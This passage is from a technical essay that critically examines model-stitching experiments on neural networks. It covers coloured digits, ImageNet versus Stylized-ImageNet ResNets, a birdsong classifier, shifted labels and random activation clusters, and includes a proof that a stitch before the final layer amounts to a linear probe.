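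Smith and colleagues argue instead that the control strengthens their case. In their account, the stitch only needs the sender's activations to form well-separated groups, one per class, whether those groups come from training, random filters or (as they also tried) random numbers. The stitch and the receiver together then amount to "a complex but fixed probe". They add, correctly, that Bansal and colleagues never required the control before comparing networks. Many users of the method probably skip it. But this makes Smith and colleagues' result a warning more about stitching without the control than about stitching itself.

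The experiments on Correlated images have the same problem in a milder form. Two untrained senders joined to the Digit receiver did better than the Digit network, though not as well as the Colour, Colour-Only and Correlated senders. Two tests with VGG19 show that the problem comes from the stitch data. When the stitch data were Digit images, in which colour is random, an untrained sender did worse the deeper the cut, as expected. When they were Correlated images, the untrained sender outperformed the Digit network stitched to itself. The receiver had the same training in both tests, but colour revealed the label only in the Correlated images.

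In one test by Smith and colleagues, performance did depend on the sender. They stitched senders to the Colour-Only network using greyscale digits as the stitch data. A digit-trained sender did better than an untrained control, which did better than the Colour-Only network stitched to itself. Digits are harder to separate than colours, so what the sender has learned matters here. The untrained sender's advantage over the Colour-Only network also suggests that training on plain patches destroys shape information that random filters would have preserved.

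### Attempts to tell the senders apart

Rank, the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies, may distinguish a colour-based sender from a shape-based one when accuracy cannot. Smith and colleagues measured it at the first layer of the receiver after the stitch, counting only directions with at least a thousandth of the variance of the strongest. For cuts before the second and third blocks, activations from the Digit sender had a clearly different rank from those from the Correlated sender, although both stitched models beat the baseline.

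Smith and colleagues write that equal ranks would not show that two senders are alike, but that unequal ranks are additional evidence that the senders learned different information. The claim about unequal ranks may be too strong. When they stitched the Digit network to itself, its rank also changed compared with the unstitched network, even though the sender and receiver held the same information by construction. Some of the difference in rank between senders may therefore be an effect of the stitch.

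They also tested whether a more restricted stitch would refuse to join networks with different cues. One way to restrict it is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the weights of the stitch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This drives many of the weights to zero, so that each of the receiver's channels can draw on only a few of the sender's. The sender in this test classified coloured digits by colour, and the receiver classified the same images by digit. For comparison, Smith and colleagues joined the colour network to itself under the same penalty.

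With λ = 0.01, both joins reached at least 99.9% accuracy at every cut, even though the penalty already made up most of the loss. Without regularisation, accuracy was above 99%. The table gives results for λ = 0.1, where the penalty starts to reduce accuracy.

| Cut before | Colour sender, digit receiver | Colour sender, colour receiver (itself) |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| Block 2 | 99.1% | 93.1% |
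| Block 3 | 99.8% | 88.2% |
| Block 4 | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| Block 5 | 66.1% | 23.1% |
| Final classifier | 99.9% | 89.0% |

At λ = 1 both joins mostly failed, with accuracy near the chance level of 10% at the last two cuts. Smith and colleagues conclude that any penalty strong enough to block the join between different cues also blocks the join of a network to itself. In fact, at four of the six cuts, the restricted stitch gave higher accuracy when it joined the colour network to the digit network than when it joined the colour network to itself, so a penalty of this strength is of very little use for identifying which networks share a cue. The accuracies also vary erratically from one cut to the next, which suggests that at this setting they depend as much on random variation in training as on the networks.

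### What the stitch learns from the stitch data

When the Digit network is stitched to itself before the first block, its accuracy on the Correlated images rises from 97.8% to 99.5%. Both parts come from the same network, so the gain must come from the stitch. Smith and colleagues regard this as evidence that the stitch does some processing of its own beyond aligning two representations, and Mai and colleagues' self-stitches on satellite photographs also indicate this. A plausible explanation is that the stitch picks up the second cue, background colour. The Digit network learned to disregard the background, but its colour still passes through the first layer, and in the Correlated images it always matches the correct label.

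*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* provides more direct evidence of this on natural images. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg marked each CIFAR-10 photograph with pixels whose colour revealed its class. In one experiment, the sender was a network trained on ten ImageNet classes at low resolution and the receiver was an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Neither had seen the pixels in training, but the stitch was trained on photographs that contained them. The researchers then compared how closely the stitched model's predictions agreed with the receiver's on test images with the usual pixels and on test images with the pixels swapped between classes. Agreement was higher with the usual pixels, so the stitch had learned to use a cue that neither network had been trained on. The effect was strongest when the pixels of each class always appeared in the same place,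 and it faded when random noise replaced the pixel pattern.

The same researchers repeated the different-cue experiment with these pixels. The sender, trained on the photographs with pixels, relied on the pixels so heavily that it scored barely above chance on ordinary CIFAR-10. The receiver was the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which does about as well with the pixels as without them. When the cut was deep in the network, the stitched model's predictions agreed closely with the receiver's, whether or not the stitch was trained with labels. Experiments on VGG-16 and two vision transformers gave the same result, at least at the last cut. The photographs in the stitch data still contained the ordinary objects, so the leak objection applies here too, but it is weaker than with the coloured digits because the sender had evidently learned almost nothing about the objects.

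The stitch's own contribution also undermines the use of stitching to rank representations. Bansal and colleagues see stitching as having an advantage over symmetric similarity scores because it can show that one representation is better than another. Smith and colleagues tested this by swapping the sender and receiver, always training and scoring the stitch on Correlated images. The table shows accuracy for the cut before the first block, averaged over five runs.

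| Network | Alone | As sender into Digit (Digit alone: 97.8%) | As receiver from Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

In the last row, Colour-Only layers improve the Digit network by about two points, and Digit layers improve the Colour-Only network by about thirty. If improving the receiver meant that the sender's layers were better, each set of layers would be better than the other. Smith and colleagues write that the Colour and Correlated receivers also gain from the Digit sender at particular cuts, but at the cut in the table the Colour network's accuracy stays about the same and the Correlated network loses nearly two points. Both networks had unstitched accuracies of 99.9% or above, so they had hardly any room to improve.

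The self-stitch explains much of the contradiction. Of the 2.1 points that the Colour-Only sender adds to the Digit receiver, 1.7 also appear when the Digit network is its own sender. The Colour-Only receiver has a very low baseline because it cannot handle the white strokes, and any stitch trained on Correlated images might correct for that. Both improvements would probably shrink if they were measured against a self-stitched receiver instead of an unstitched one. For the Digit receiver, the Colour-Only sender's advantage over the Digit sender would be 0.4 points.

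Stitching in both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega require, does not reveal the difference between these networks either. Their score divides the stitched model's accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy in each direction and takes the lower ratio. For Digit and Colour-Only both ratios are above 1, so the pair gets a perfect score, even though one network recognises only shapes and the other was trained on images without shapes.

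### Texture and shape in ImageNet

Coloured digits are a toy problem, so Smith and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized networks. They drew on *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, mostly preserves the outlines of objects, but a cat's fur no longer looks like fur. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet has a top-five accuracy of 92.9% on the original photographs and 16.4% on the stylized ones. The same architecture trained on the stylized images gets 79.0% on those and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which it was not trained on.

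Geirhos and colleagues also showed both networks images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the ImageNet network's answer matched one of the two, it matched the shape 22% of the time, compared with 81% for the Stylized network and 96% for human observers. This is why the first network is commonly described as texture-based and the second as shape-based.

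This description is now disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small local shapes. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticises the shape-bias score because it is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. For the stitching experiment, the name of the cue matters less than whether the two networks use different cues. The fall from 92.9% to 16.4% is good evidence that they do, since the ImageNet network depends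 on something that the painting styles remove and the Stylized network can do without.

Smith and colleagues stitched the two ResNet-50 networks in both directions at six cuts, and trained and evaluated each stitch on the sender's kind of image. The table shows the top-1 accuracy of the stitched models.

| Cut before | ImageNet sender, Stylized receiver (ordinary photographs) | Stylized sender, ImageNet receiver (stylized images) |
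|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 58.4% | 10.6% |
| Block 2 | 58.6% | 11.2% |
| Block 3 | 61.5% | 17.6% |
| Block 4 | 65.3% | 30.3% |
| Block 5 | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Final classifier | 74.3% | 49.2% |

The ImageNet sender fits the Stylized receiver from block 3 onwards, judged against the Stylized network's own accuracy of 60.18% on ordinary photographs. Smith and colleagues present this as further evidence that stitching cannot distinguish networks with different biases. They report that stitching fails in the other direction, where the Stylized sender never comes near the ImageNet network's 76.13%.

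The accuracy of both joins rises with depth, the reverse of the pattern among related datasets in the previous section. There the stitch data came from the receiver's task, so every sender layer replaced a layer that was trained for the job. Here the stitch data come from the sender's task, so a deeper cut leaves more of the work to layers trained for it. At the last cut the receiver hardly matters. All that remains of it is a linear classifier, a matrix *C* with one row for each of the 1,000 classes and one column for each of 2,048 channels. The stitch before it is also linear, with weights *W*, so together they compute

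$$C\,W z$$

plus an offset, where *z* stands for the sender's activations. If the rows of *C* are linearly independent, then for any other linear classifier *M* there is a *W* with $CW = M$, and this includes the sender's own final layer. The stitch can therefore undo the receiver's classifier completely and put the sender's in its place. It is no surprise that the ImageNet sender reaches 74.3% here, just below the 76.13% it achieves alone, and this figure reveals nothing about the Stylized network.

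The cuts in the middle are more informative, but their margins are smaller. At block 3 the join beats the baseline by 1.3 points in a single run, while a self-stitch alone gained 1.7 points with the coloured digits. The margins at blocks 4 and 5 are about five and ten points, but even these do not necessarily show that a texture-based representation fits a shape-based receiver. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that shape can be read out of the hidden layers of networks that mostly decide by texture. The ImageNet sender may thus be supplying the Stylized receiver with the shapes the receiver was trained to use, and this experiment has no control like the plain colour patches to rule out such a leak.

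### Why one direction fails, and the choice of baseline

Smith and colleagues attribute the failure of the Stylized sender mainly to its difficult task. The Stylized network's top answer is correct for only 56.18% of stylized images, so its activations separate the classes less well than the ImageNet network's do on ordinary photographs. They note that Geirhos and colleagues did not necessarily aim for competitive performance, and that a better-trained Stylized network might stitch successfully. Smith and colleagues also mention that a stitch can fail because training did not find a good mapping, and they trained for 20 passes through the data without any tuning.

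The first explanation is convincing for the later cuts. To match the 76.13% baseline, the hybrid would have to classify stylized images about 20 points better than the sender, which was trained on them and reaches 56.18%. At the last cut the hybrid reaches 49.2%, within seven points of the sender's own accuracy. But a hard task does not explain the 10.6% at block 1. At that cut the ImageNet receiver does nearly all the processing, and it has learned to use local patterns that the painting styles have replaced. A single linear stitch near the input cannot combine contours over long distances, which stylized images require. If this is right, the early cuts in this direction do detect a difference of cue. The coloured-digit experiment could not detect one because the colour of a patch needs no further processing.

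Whether the join "fails" depends on the baseline. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty on a single task, so the baseline is the receiver's accuracy on the stitch data. For the ImageNet network on stylized images, this is 7.15%. Stitching from the Stylized network gives higher accuracy than this at every cut, and under this baseline the two networks are compatible in both directions. Smith and colleagues normally use the receiver's accuracy on its own task. When the Stylized network is the receiver, however, they use its accuracy on ordinary photographs, because that is higher than its accuracy on stylized images. They do not use a third possible baseline, the unstitched sender's accuracy on the stitch data.

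| Baseline | ImageNet sender, Stylized receiver | Stylized sender, ImageNet receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver on its own task | 56.18%: passes at all six cuts | 76.13%: fails at all six |
| Receiver on the stitch data | 60.18%: passes at the last four | 7.15%: passes at all six |
| Sender on the stitch data | 76.13%: fails at all six | 56.18%: fails at all six |

At the last cut, the same stitched model with the Stylized sender has a penalty of 27 points against the first of these baselines and minus 42 against the second. Comparing it with the receiver's accuracy on the stitch data shows whether the sender's layers are an improvement for this kind of image, as one would expect for stylized images. Comparing it with the sender's accuracy shows how much is lost by using the receiver's late layers instead of the sender's own. Comparing it with the receiver's accuracy on its own task involves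 two different sets of images, so the result partly depends on which set is harder.

Stitching the receiver, here the ImageNet network, to itself and training the stitch on stylized images would give a fairer reference than any of them. The result could be compared with the 10.6% to 49.2% that the Stylized sender achieves. If the Stylized sender did better, the stitch adapting the receiver to unfamiliar images could not explain the difference.

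## Joining networks that share neither inputs nor labels

The ImageNet and Stylized networks rely on different cues, but both have the same thousand outputs, so "goldfish" has the same place in each. A network trained to recognise birds by their song has no output for goldfish. Smith and colleagues nevertheless joined an ImageNet network to the final layer of a birdsong classifier, and the hybrid sorted photographs into ten classes with 88.4% accuracy. The birdsong classifier alone identifies only 78.0% of its recordings correctly. Task-loss training seems to teach the stitch to steer each class of photograph towards the receiver output the researcher assigned to it. Shared general features such as edges explain the result less well, because the hybrid did far worse at early cuts, where the two networks should have the most in common.

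### Which output stands for which class

For task-loss training, a label is just the number of an output. When the sender and receiver learned the same classes, output 3 means the same thing in both networks. When they did not, the researcher has to choose which of the receiver's outputs will count as correct for each of the sender's classes. Write π for this pairing. The stitch then solves

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>\ell}(s(A_{\le \ell}(x))),\, \pi(y)\big)$$

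This formula does not depend on what output π(*y*) stood for when the receiver was trained. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair ten classes with ten outputs, and none is more correct than the others. Smith and colleagues used the first ten ImageNet classes, which in the standard ordering are seven fish (tench, goldfish, three sharks and two rays) and three birds (cock, hen and ostrich). The stitch therefore had to turn photographs of a tench into activations that the birdsong network assigns to one particular bird species, presumably determined only by the order in which the two datasets list their classes.

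*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* notes that this kind of training uses only the sender and the labels, never the receiver's own response to the inputs. It calls training on outputs potentially "overly forgiving", because the stitch can exploit irregularities in how the networks reach their decisions. Replacing the labels with the receiver's own output scores would not help here, because the birdsong network would have to supply the answers for photographs of fish. Its top answer for the ten image classes matches the assigned output only 6.59% of the time, below the 10% expected from guessing.

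A receiver with ten outputs can distinguish at most ten classes, so the ImageNet network could only be tested on a ten-class subset. A receiver with more outputs than there are classes is not a problem, because the stitch can leave the extra outputs unused.

An arbitrary pairing also works for networks that produce images. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, to a decoder trained on handwritten digits. In one version, they paired each kind of garment with a digit, such as bags with 0 and coats with 1, matched the images within each pair at random, and trained the stitch to make the decoder draw the matching digit. The hybrid drew digit-like shapes when given pictures of clothes, and an encoder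 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar results. The digits were blurry. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the random matching, because the stitch can at best produce an average of all the images of a digit.

### Before the last layer, a stitch is a linear probe

At the last cut, every pairing is available, because a linear stitch can undo the receiver's linear classifier, as it could with the ImageNet and Stylized networks. The classifier computes the scores $W_B u + b_B$ from its input *u*, where $W_B$ has one row for each of the *k* classes and one column for each of the *d* features. The stitch supplies $u = Sz + t$, where *z* is the sender's activations, and *S* and *t* are the stitch's weights and offsets.

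Now take any linear classifier on the sender's activations, with scores $Mz + m$. Suppose that $W_B$ has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Then $W_B W_B^\top$ has an inverse, and the pseudoinverse of $W_B$ is

$$W_B^{+} = W_B^\top (W_B W_B^\top)^{-1}, \qquad W_B W_B^{+} = I$$

Setting $S = W_B^{+} M$ and $t = W_B^{+}(m - b_B)$ gives

$$W_B (S z + t) + b_B = M z + (m - b_B) + b_B = M z + m$$

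So the stitched model can reproduce every linear classifier on the sender's activations. It can't compute anything else, because a linear stitch followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier. Training the stitch before the last layer is therefore equivalent to training a linear probe on the sender, with the same best possible loss. The proof depends on the receiver's training only through the rank of $W_B$, and a random matrix with at least as many columns as rows practically always has full row rank.

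A small example shows how the stitch can swap two labels. Let the receiver have three features and two classes, cat and dog, with no offsets and

$$W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An input with activations (3, 1, 2) gets a score of 5 for cat and 3 for dog. To make the network call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, let *M* be $W_B$ with its rows exchanged. The formulas give

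$$W_B^{+} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = W_B^{+} M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This stitch turns (3, 1, 2) into (1/3, 7/3, 8/3), and the unchanged classifier now gives cat a score of 3 and dog a score of 5. A stitch that swaps the first two features produces (1, 3, 2) and the same two scores. The two results differ by a multiple of (1, 1, −1), which $W_B$ maps to zero, so the difference doesn't affect the scores. Whenever there are more features than classes, infinitely many stitches produce the same scores, and the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest weights.

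The batch normalisations on either side of the convolution do not affect the conclusion of the proof. After training, each one is fixed: it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. Write $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the diagonal matrices that hold the multipliers. Apart from a constant, the scores are then $W_B D_2 S D_1 z$, and the choice

$$S = D_2^{-1} W_B^{+} M D_1^{-1}$$

turns them into $Mz$ again. The convolution's offsets take care of the constant. This works as long as none of the multipliers is zero.

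The rank condition fails for a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes but only 512 features before its classifier. The rows of $W_B$ cannot all be independent, so the receiver still restricts the scores that a stitch can produce. A ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, doesn't have this problem, and neither do the ten-class networks. The condition is also slightly stricter than necessary, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between scores. If the rows of $W_B$ sum to zero but are otherwise independent, the stitch can still produce any differences.

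The stitching penalty at the last cut therefore compares two unrelated quantities, how well a linear probe does on the sender and how well the receiver does on whatever task sets the baseline. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the loss of the best stitch minus the receiver's own loss, when positive, measures how much the receiver's activations add to what the stitched model can use to predict the label. At the last cut, the receiver affects this difference only through its own loss. Bansal and colleagues attribute stitching's advantage over linear probes to the nonlinear late layers, but none of those layers remain after this cut.

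The derivation also implies that a stitch at the last cut can reproduce the sender's own classifier. If a last-cut hybrid does worse than the sender on the same images, the cause must therefore be the training of the stitch. The shortfalls of the ImageNet and Stylized senders at that cut are not evidence that the two networks are incompatible.

Rai and Ganguly (2026) already leave out the last cut in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, where they stitch networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Their networks have six attention blocks, and they report cuts after only the first five. They argue that a cut after the sixth, unlike the others, measures whether a linear map can re-encode a finished summary of the jet for another network's classifier. Their receiver has more than a single linear layer after that cut, so the algebra above does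 not apply exactly. The results at this cut were also erratic. With one of the two networks as receiver, hybrids lost about half of their background rejection, which is the number of unwanted jets for each one wrongly accepted. The loss varied by a factor of three between training runs, while a more commonly reported measure of accuracy hardly changed.

### A network stitched to itself with every label moved by one

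Smith and colleagues also tested relabelling on its own, using one network and one dataset at a time. They trained a ResNet-18 on greyscale digits, cut it, rejoined the halves with a stitch, and trained the stitch on the same digits with every label moved up by one, so a 7 was labelled 8 and a 9 presumably 0. They repeated this with networks trained on the plain colour patches and on the Correlated digits. The baselines were 99% for the greyscale digits and 100% for the other two.

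The derivation guarantees that stitching works at the last cut. If *P* is the matrix that moves every score down by one place, the stitch $S = W_B^{+} P W_B$ makes the network give exactly the shifted answers. Nothing guarantees that a solution exists at earlier cuts. Smith and colleagues found that the stitched models matched the baseline mainly at the later cuts, and that results at early cuts depended on the dataset. On colour patches, some networks were perfect even with the cut before the first block. On greyscale digits, accuracy always dropped somewhat at early cuts and recovered at later ones. Shifts of two and three places also worked, and when Smith and colleagues tried all ten shifts on one of the digit networks, the accuracy curves were similar for every shift except zero.

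A shift of zero is a useful exception because the stitch only needs to pass the activations on unchanged. The sender, receiver and images are the same in both cases, and the sender's activations contain all the information the receiver normally uses, so the drop at early cuts can only come from the difficulty of relabelling.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the classes may be clustered very differently in the early layers, but they did not investigate this. Colours may also be easier because of how the stitch works. To make the receiver answer "green" to a red patch, the stitch only has to change the patch's colour, which a 1×1 convolution can do because the change is the same everywhere. To make the receiver answer "8" to a 7, the stitch would have to add strokes where the 7 has none.

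Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching aligns representations that contain different information. They argue that a network must represent a 0 differently from a 1 to tell them apart, yet the stitch maps the sender's 0 to the receiver's 1. This is true of the individual digits, but it does not show that two networks with different information can be joined, since the sender and receiver here are halves of the same network. Shifting the labels doesn't change the information either, because knowing that a digit is a 7 means knowing that its shifted label is 8. Almudévar and Ortega's condition for a perfect stitch is therefore met for the shifted labels whenever it is met for the original ones.

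The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a stitch maps the sender's "seven" to the receiver's "seven", because a stitch that maps every digit to the wrong one can score equally well. Accuracy on relabelled data can only show that the sender separates the classes and that the receiver has enough outputs to assign one to each class.

### Photographs in a birdsong classifier

For the birdsong experiment, Smith and colleagues converted recordings of ten species from xeno-canto, a public collection of bird sounds, into spectrograms. A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time on one axis and pitch on the other, so an ordinary image network can process it. They trained a ResNet-50 on the spectrograms from random weights, and it reached 77.98% accuracy after a search over several training settings. The sender was a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, and the stitch data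 were photographs from the ten classes of fish and birds.

| Cut before | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 15.4% | 63.8% |
| Block 2 | 19.0% | 68.4% |
| Block 3 | 25.0% | 76.4% |
| Block 4 | 46.2% | 88.6% |
| Block 5 | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| Final classifier | 88.4% | 99.8% |
| *Birdsong network on its own task* | *77.98%* | *96.07%* |
| *Random guessing* | *10%* | *50%* |

Only the join before the final classifier beats the baseline on top-1 accuracy, and it is also the only cut where the derivation applies. With ten classes and 2,048 features, the birdsong network's last layer almost certainly meets the rank condition. The 88.4% therefore measures how well a linear probe can separate ten kinds of photograph using the activations of a network trained to recognise those same classes. A classifier trained on traffic noise, or a random matrix of the same size, would have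 allowed the same result.

Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five best guesses, also passes before block 5, with 98.6% against 96.07%. But this measure is lenient when there are only ten classes. Random guessing scores 50%, and a hybrid that confuses all three sharks with one another can still get every shark right. At the first cut, top-5 accuracy is 63.8%, but top-1 accuracy is only 15.4%, about five points better than guessing.

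The failure before block 5 on top-1 accuracy is also uncertain. The stitched models' scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images, or 50 per class. With so few images, a score of 75.6% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the gap to the baseline is 2.4 points. Smith and colleagues ran the experiment once and did not tune the training of the stitch. Slightly better training or another sample of images could well have produced a pass. The result is better described as a near miss, which means that a trained part of the birdsong network before its final layer can also be made to sort photographs quite well.

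Whether a cut passes also depends on how accurately the birdsong network recognises birds from sound, although the stitched model receives no bird recordings. If that accuracy had been 90%, all six cuts would have failed on top-1, and if it had been 75%, two would have passed. If the baseline is instead the birdsong network's 6.59% accuracy on the photographs, every cut passes, including the hybrid that is right 15.4% of the time.

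The claim that one can stitch an ImageNet network to a birdsong network thus depends mainly on results at a cut where the receiver makes no difference. Smith and colleagues say that they base their claims on the controlled experiments and offer those on larger networks as supporting evidence. The birdsong result supports their conclusion that a passing score is not evidence of shared information, but for a simpler reason than the experiment might suggest, which is that a passing score at the last cut is not evidence about the receiver.

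### Why earlier cuts are harder

Accuracy in the birdsong experiment rises with each later cut, as it did for the ImageNet and Stylized networks, again partly because a later cut uses more of the sender's layers, which were trained for the task. At an early cut, the receiver's remaining layers have to finish separating tenches from goldfish, although they were trained only on pictures of sounds.

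The stitch is more restricted at early cuts, because a 1×1 convolution can mix the channels at each position but cannot move information between positions. Bansal and colleagues chose it partly because it cannot undo a shuffle of an image's pixels, which destroys spatial structure, so the shuffled version correctly scores as a worse representation. In a ResNet-50 with images of the usual size, the activations start as a 56×56 grid with 64 channels and reach the final classifier as a single position with 2,048 channels. The convolution is therefore an unrestricted matrix at the last cut, while at the first cut it must apply the same mixture of 64 channels at all 3,136 positions.

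Smith and colleagues mention the same limitation for VGG19, whose early layers keep a 32×32 grid where their ResNet-18 has a 7×7 grid. When they fed artificial activations into some VGG19 receivers, the results varied a lot. They suggest that it may be harder for the stitch to create the patterns a receiver needs when each channel has 21 times as many positions. They also suggest that ResNets might be easier to stitch because their skip connections let activations bypass some layers. They did not test either idea.

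The third difficulty is that the receiver's remaining layers are nonlinear and fixed. At the last cut, one can choose the scores and solve for the activations that produce them. No such formula exists when several nonlinear layers separate the cut from the scores. Suitable activations do exist at any cut, since a real recording of a given species will usually produce them, but a linear stitch may not be able to produce them from photographs of a tench.

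However, a stitch can work without imitating a real recording. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it may find a generic and unrealistic set of the features that matter most to the receiving layer. They compare this set to an "average" human, or to an adversarial input, which is designed to make a network give a particular answer. Balogh and Jelasity found that training a stitch on task loss can produce activations far outside the receiver's usual range. This may have happened before blocks 4 and 5 of the birdsong network, where the hybrid reached 46.2% and 75.6% on inputs that sound nothing like birds, but Smith and colleagues did not look at the activations.

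If position limits the stitch, a larger convolution that also combines neighbouring positions should do better at early cuts. Bansal and colleagues compared kernels from 1×1 to 9×9 between two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and found that kernel size had minimal impact. Their result doesn't show whether kernel size matters for unrelated networks. Two CIFAR-10 networks already combine positions in ways that suit the same photographs, so the stitch has nothing spatial to add, whereas a birdsong network combines positions in ways that suit spectrograms.

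More powerful stitches can bridge large gaps. *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (Traft, 2026) resized the grid of activations by interpolation and replaced the linear stitch with a nonlinear one. The resulting stitch joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a transformer with a quite different structure, and came close to the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet. Both networks were built for the same task, so the result does not test stitching between unrelated networks, but it does show that a poor score may be due more to the stitch than to the networks. However, a more powerful stitch can do more of the classification itself, which makes the control with an untrained sender even more necessary.

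## Random clusters in place of a sender

The birdsong hybrid had a real sender, trained to recognise the photographs that the hybrid sorted. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues replaced the sender's activations with random numbers, grouped into one cluster per class, and trained a stitch to feed these into networks trained on digits or on ImageNet. The random numbers were not computed from images, so they carried no information about any image. Most of the stitched networks still matched or beat the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

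### How the clusters are made

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a cut in the receiver and note the shape of the activations expected there. For a ResNet-18 cut before its second block, this is 64 channels on a 7×7 grid, or 3,136 numbers.
2. For each class *k*, draw 3,136 random numbers between 0 and 1. This pattern is the centre $c_k$ of the class.
3. Make 6,000 training samples per class by adding fresh noise to every number in the centre, then clamp the results so that none falls below 0 or above 1.
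4. Train only the stitch, so that the frozen receiver gives output *k* for samples of class *k*.
5. Make 1,000 new samples per class around the same centres and measure the accuracy on them.

Each sample is therefore

$$z = \mathrm{clamp}(c_k + \sigma\varepsilon,\; 0,\; 1)$$

where ε is a vector of independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and colleagues call σ the radius of the cluster and set it to 0.1 in all but one experiment. They draw new centres for every cut.

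The simulated sender is in effect a lookup table that maps each label to an arbitrary pattern and adds a little noise. The test samples add new noise to the same patterns used in training, so the score measures how well the stitched model tolerates noise. Unlike a test on new photographs, it does not measure whether the model can handle patterns absent from the training data.

Random clusters stitched to the Digit network as receiver reached what Smith and colleagues call full stitching compatibility. As they expected, the rank of the activations just after the stitch differed from the rank with a real sender. They attribute this success, like that of the untrained senders, to how well separated the classes are.

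### Whether separability explains the success

Smith and colleagues considered it likely that the clusters were highly separable but did not verify it. A short calculation does. The difference between two independent numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Over *d* numbers, the squared distance between two centres is therefore about *d*/6, and for the cut in the procedure above the distance is about

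$$\sqrt{3136/6} \approx 22.9$$

A sample ends up in the wrong cluster only if the noise carries it past the midpoint between two centres, 11.4 units away. Along the line joining the centres, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, however many dimensions there are. The midpoint is therefore about 114 standard deviations away, so a simple linear classifier would practically never make a mistake.

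Smith and colleagues tested their explanation by widening the clusters and measuring the accuracy again. They used two ResNet-18 receivers, one trained on MNIST and one on plain colour patches, both cut before the third block.

| Receiver | Alone | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.99 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Colour-Only | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

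Stitching accuracy falls as the noise increases. The paper attributes this to the clusters becoming less separable, but they overlap far too little for that to be the reason. At this cut the activations form 128 channels on a 4×4 grid, or 2,048 numbers, so two centres are about 18.5 apart. The midpoint between them is 18 standard deviations from each centre at a radius of 0.5 and nine at a radius of 1.0. Clamping pulls the centres closer together, which lowers the second figure to about eight. Even then, a linear classifier on all 2,048 numbers would make essentially no errors, while the stitched model misclassifies 4% of the samples. The radius would have to be about four before the midpoint came within two standard deviations.

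The errors more likely come from the limits of the stitch and the frozen layers behind it. The 1×1 convolution receives only 128 numbers at each grid position, and at a radius of 1.0 the midpoint between two classes is only about two standard deviations from either class's center. The receiver's layers then have to combine evidence from 16 positions, which they were never trained to do for random patterns. Training was also short, with four passes through the data in the standard setting.

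So the test supports only the claim that a stitch and receiver perform better on tight clusters than on loose ones, which is weaker than what Smith and colleagues claim. The result also comes from one network of each kind, and the score differences across the two smallest steps in radius are within measurement noise. The Colour-Only network scores slightly higher at 1.0 than at 0.99.

The two receivers respond almost identically to the noise, but only one ever meets the usual criterion. The MNIST receiver passes at a radius of 0.5 and fails from 0.9, while the Colour-Only receiver fails at every radius because it scores 100% on its own easy task. Smith and colleagues remark that tuning the noise can make the stitching penalty positive, negative or zero.

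### A thousand clusters in an ImageNet network

Ten clusters in a small network might be an easy case, so Smith and colleagues generated 1,000 clusters and stitched them into an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that classifies 76.13% of ordinary photographs correctly. The third column below gives the same separability calculation for each cut, using ResNet-50's standard activation shapes.

| Cut before | Channels × grid | Standard deviations from centre to midpoint | Top-1 accuracy |
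|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 64 × 56×56 | 914 | 4.77% |
| Block 2 | 256 × 56×56 | 1,829 | 4.11% |
| Block 3 | 512 × 28×28 | 1,293 | 96.59% |
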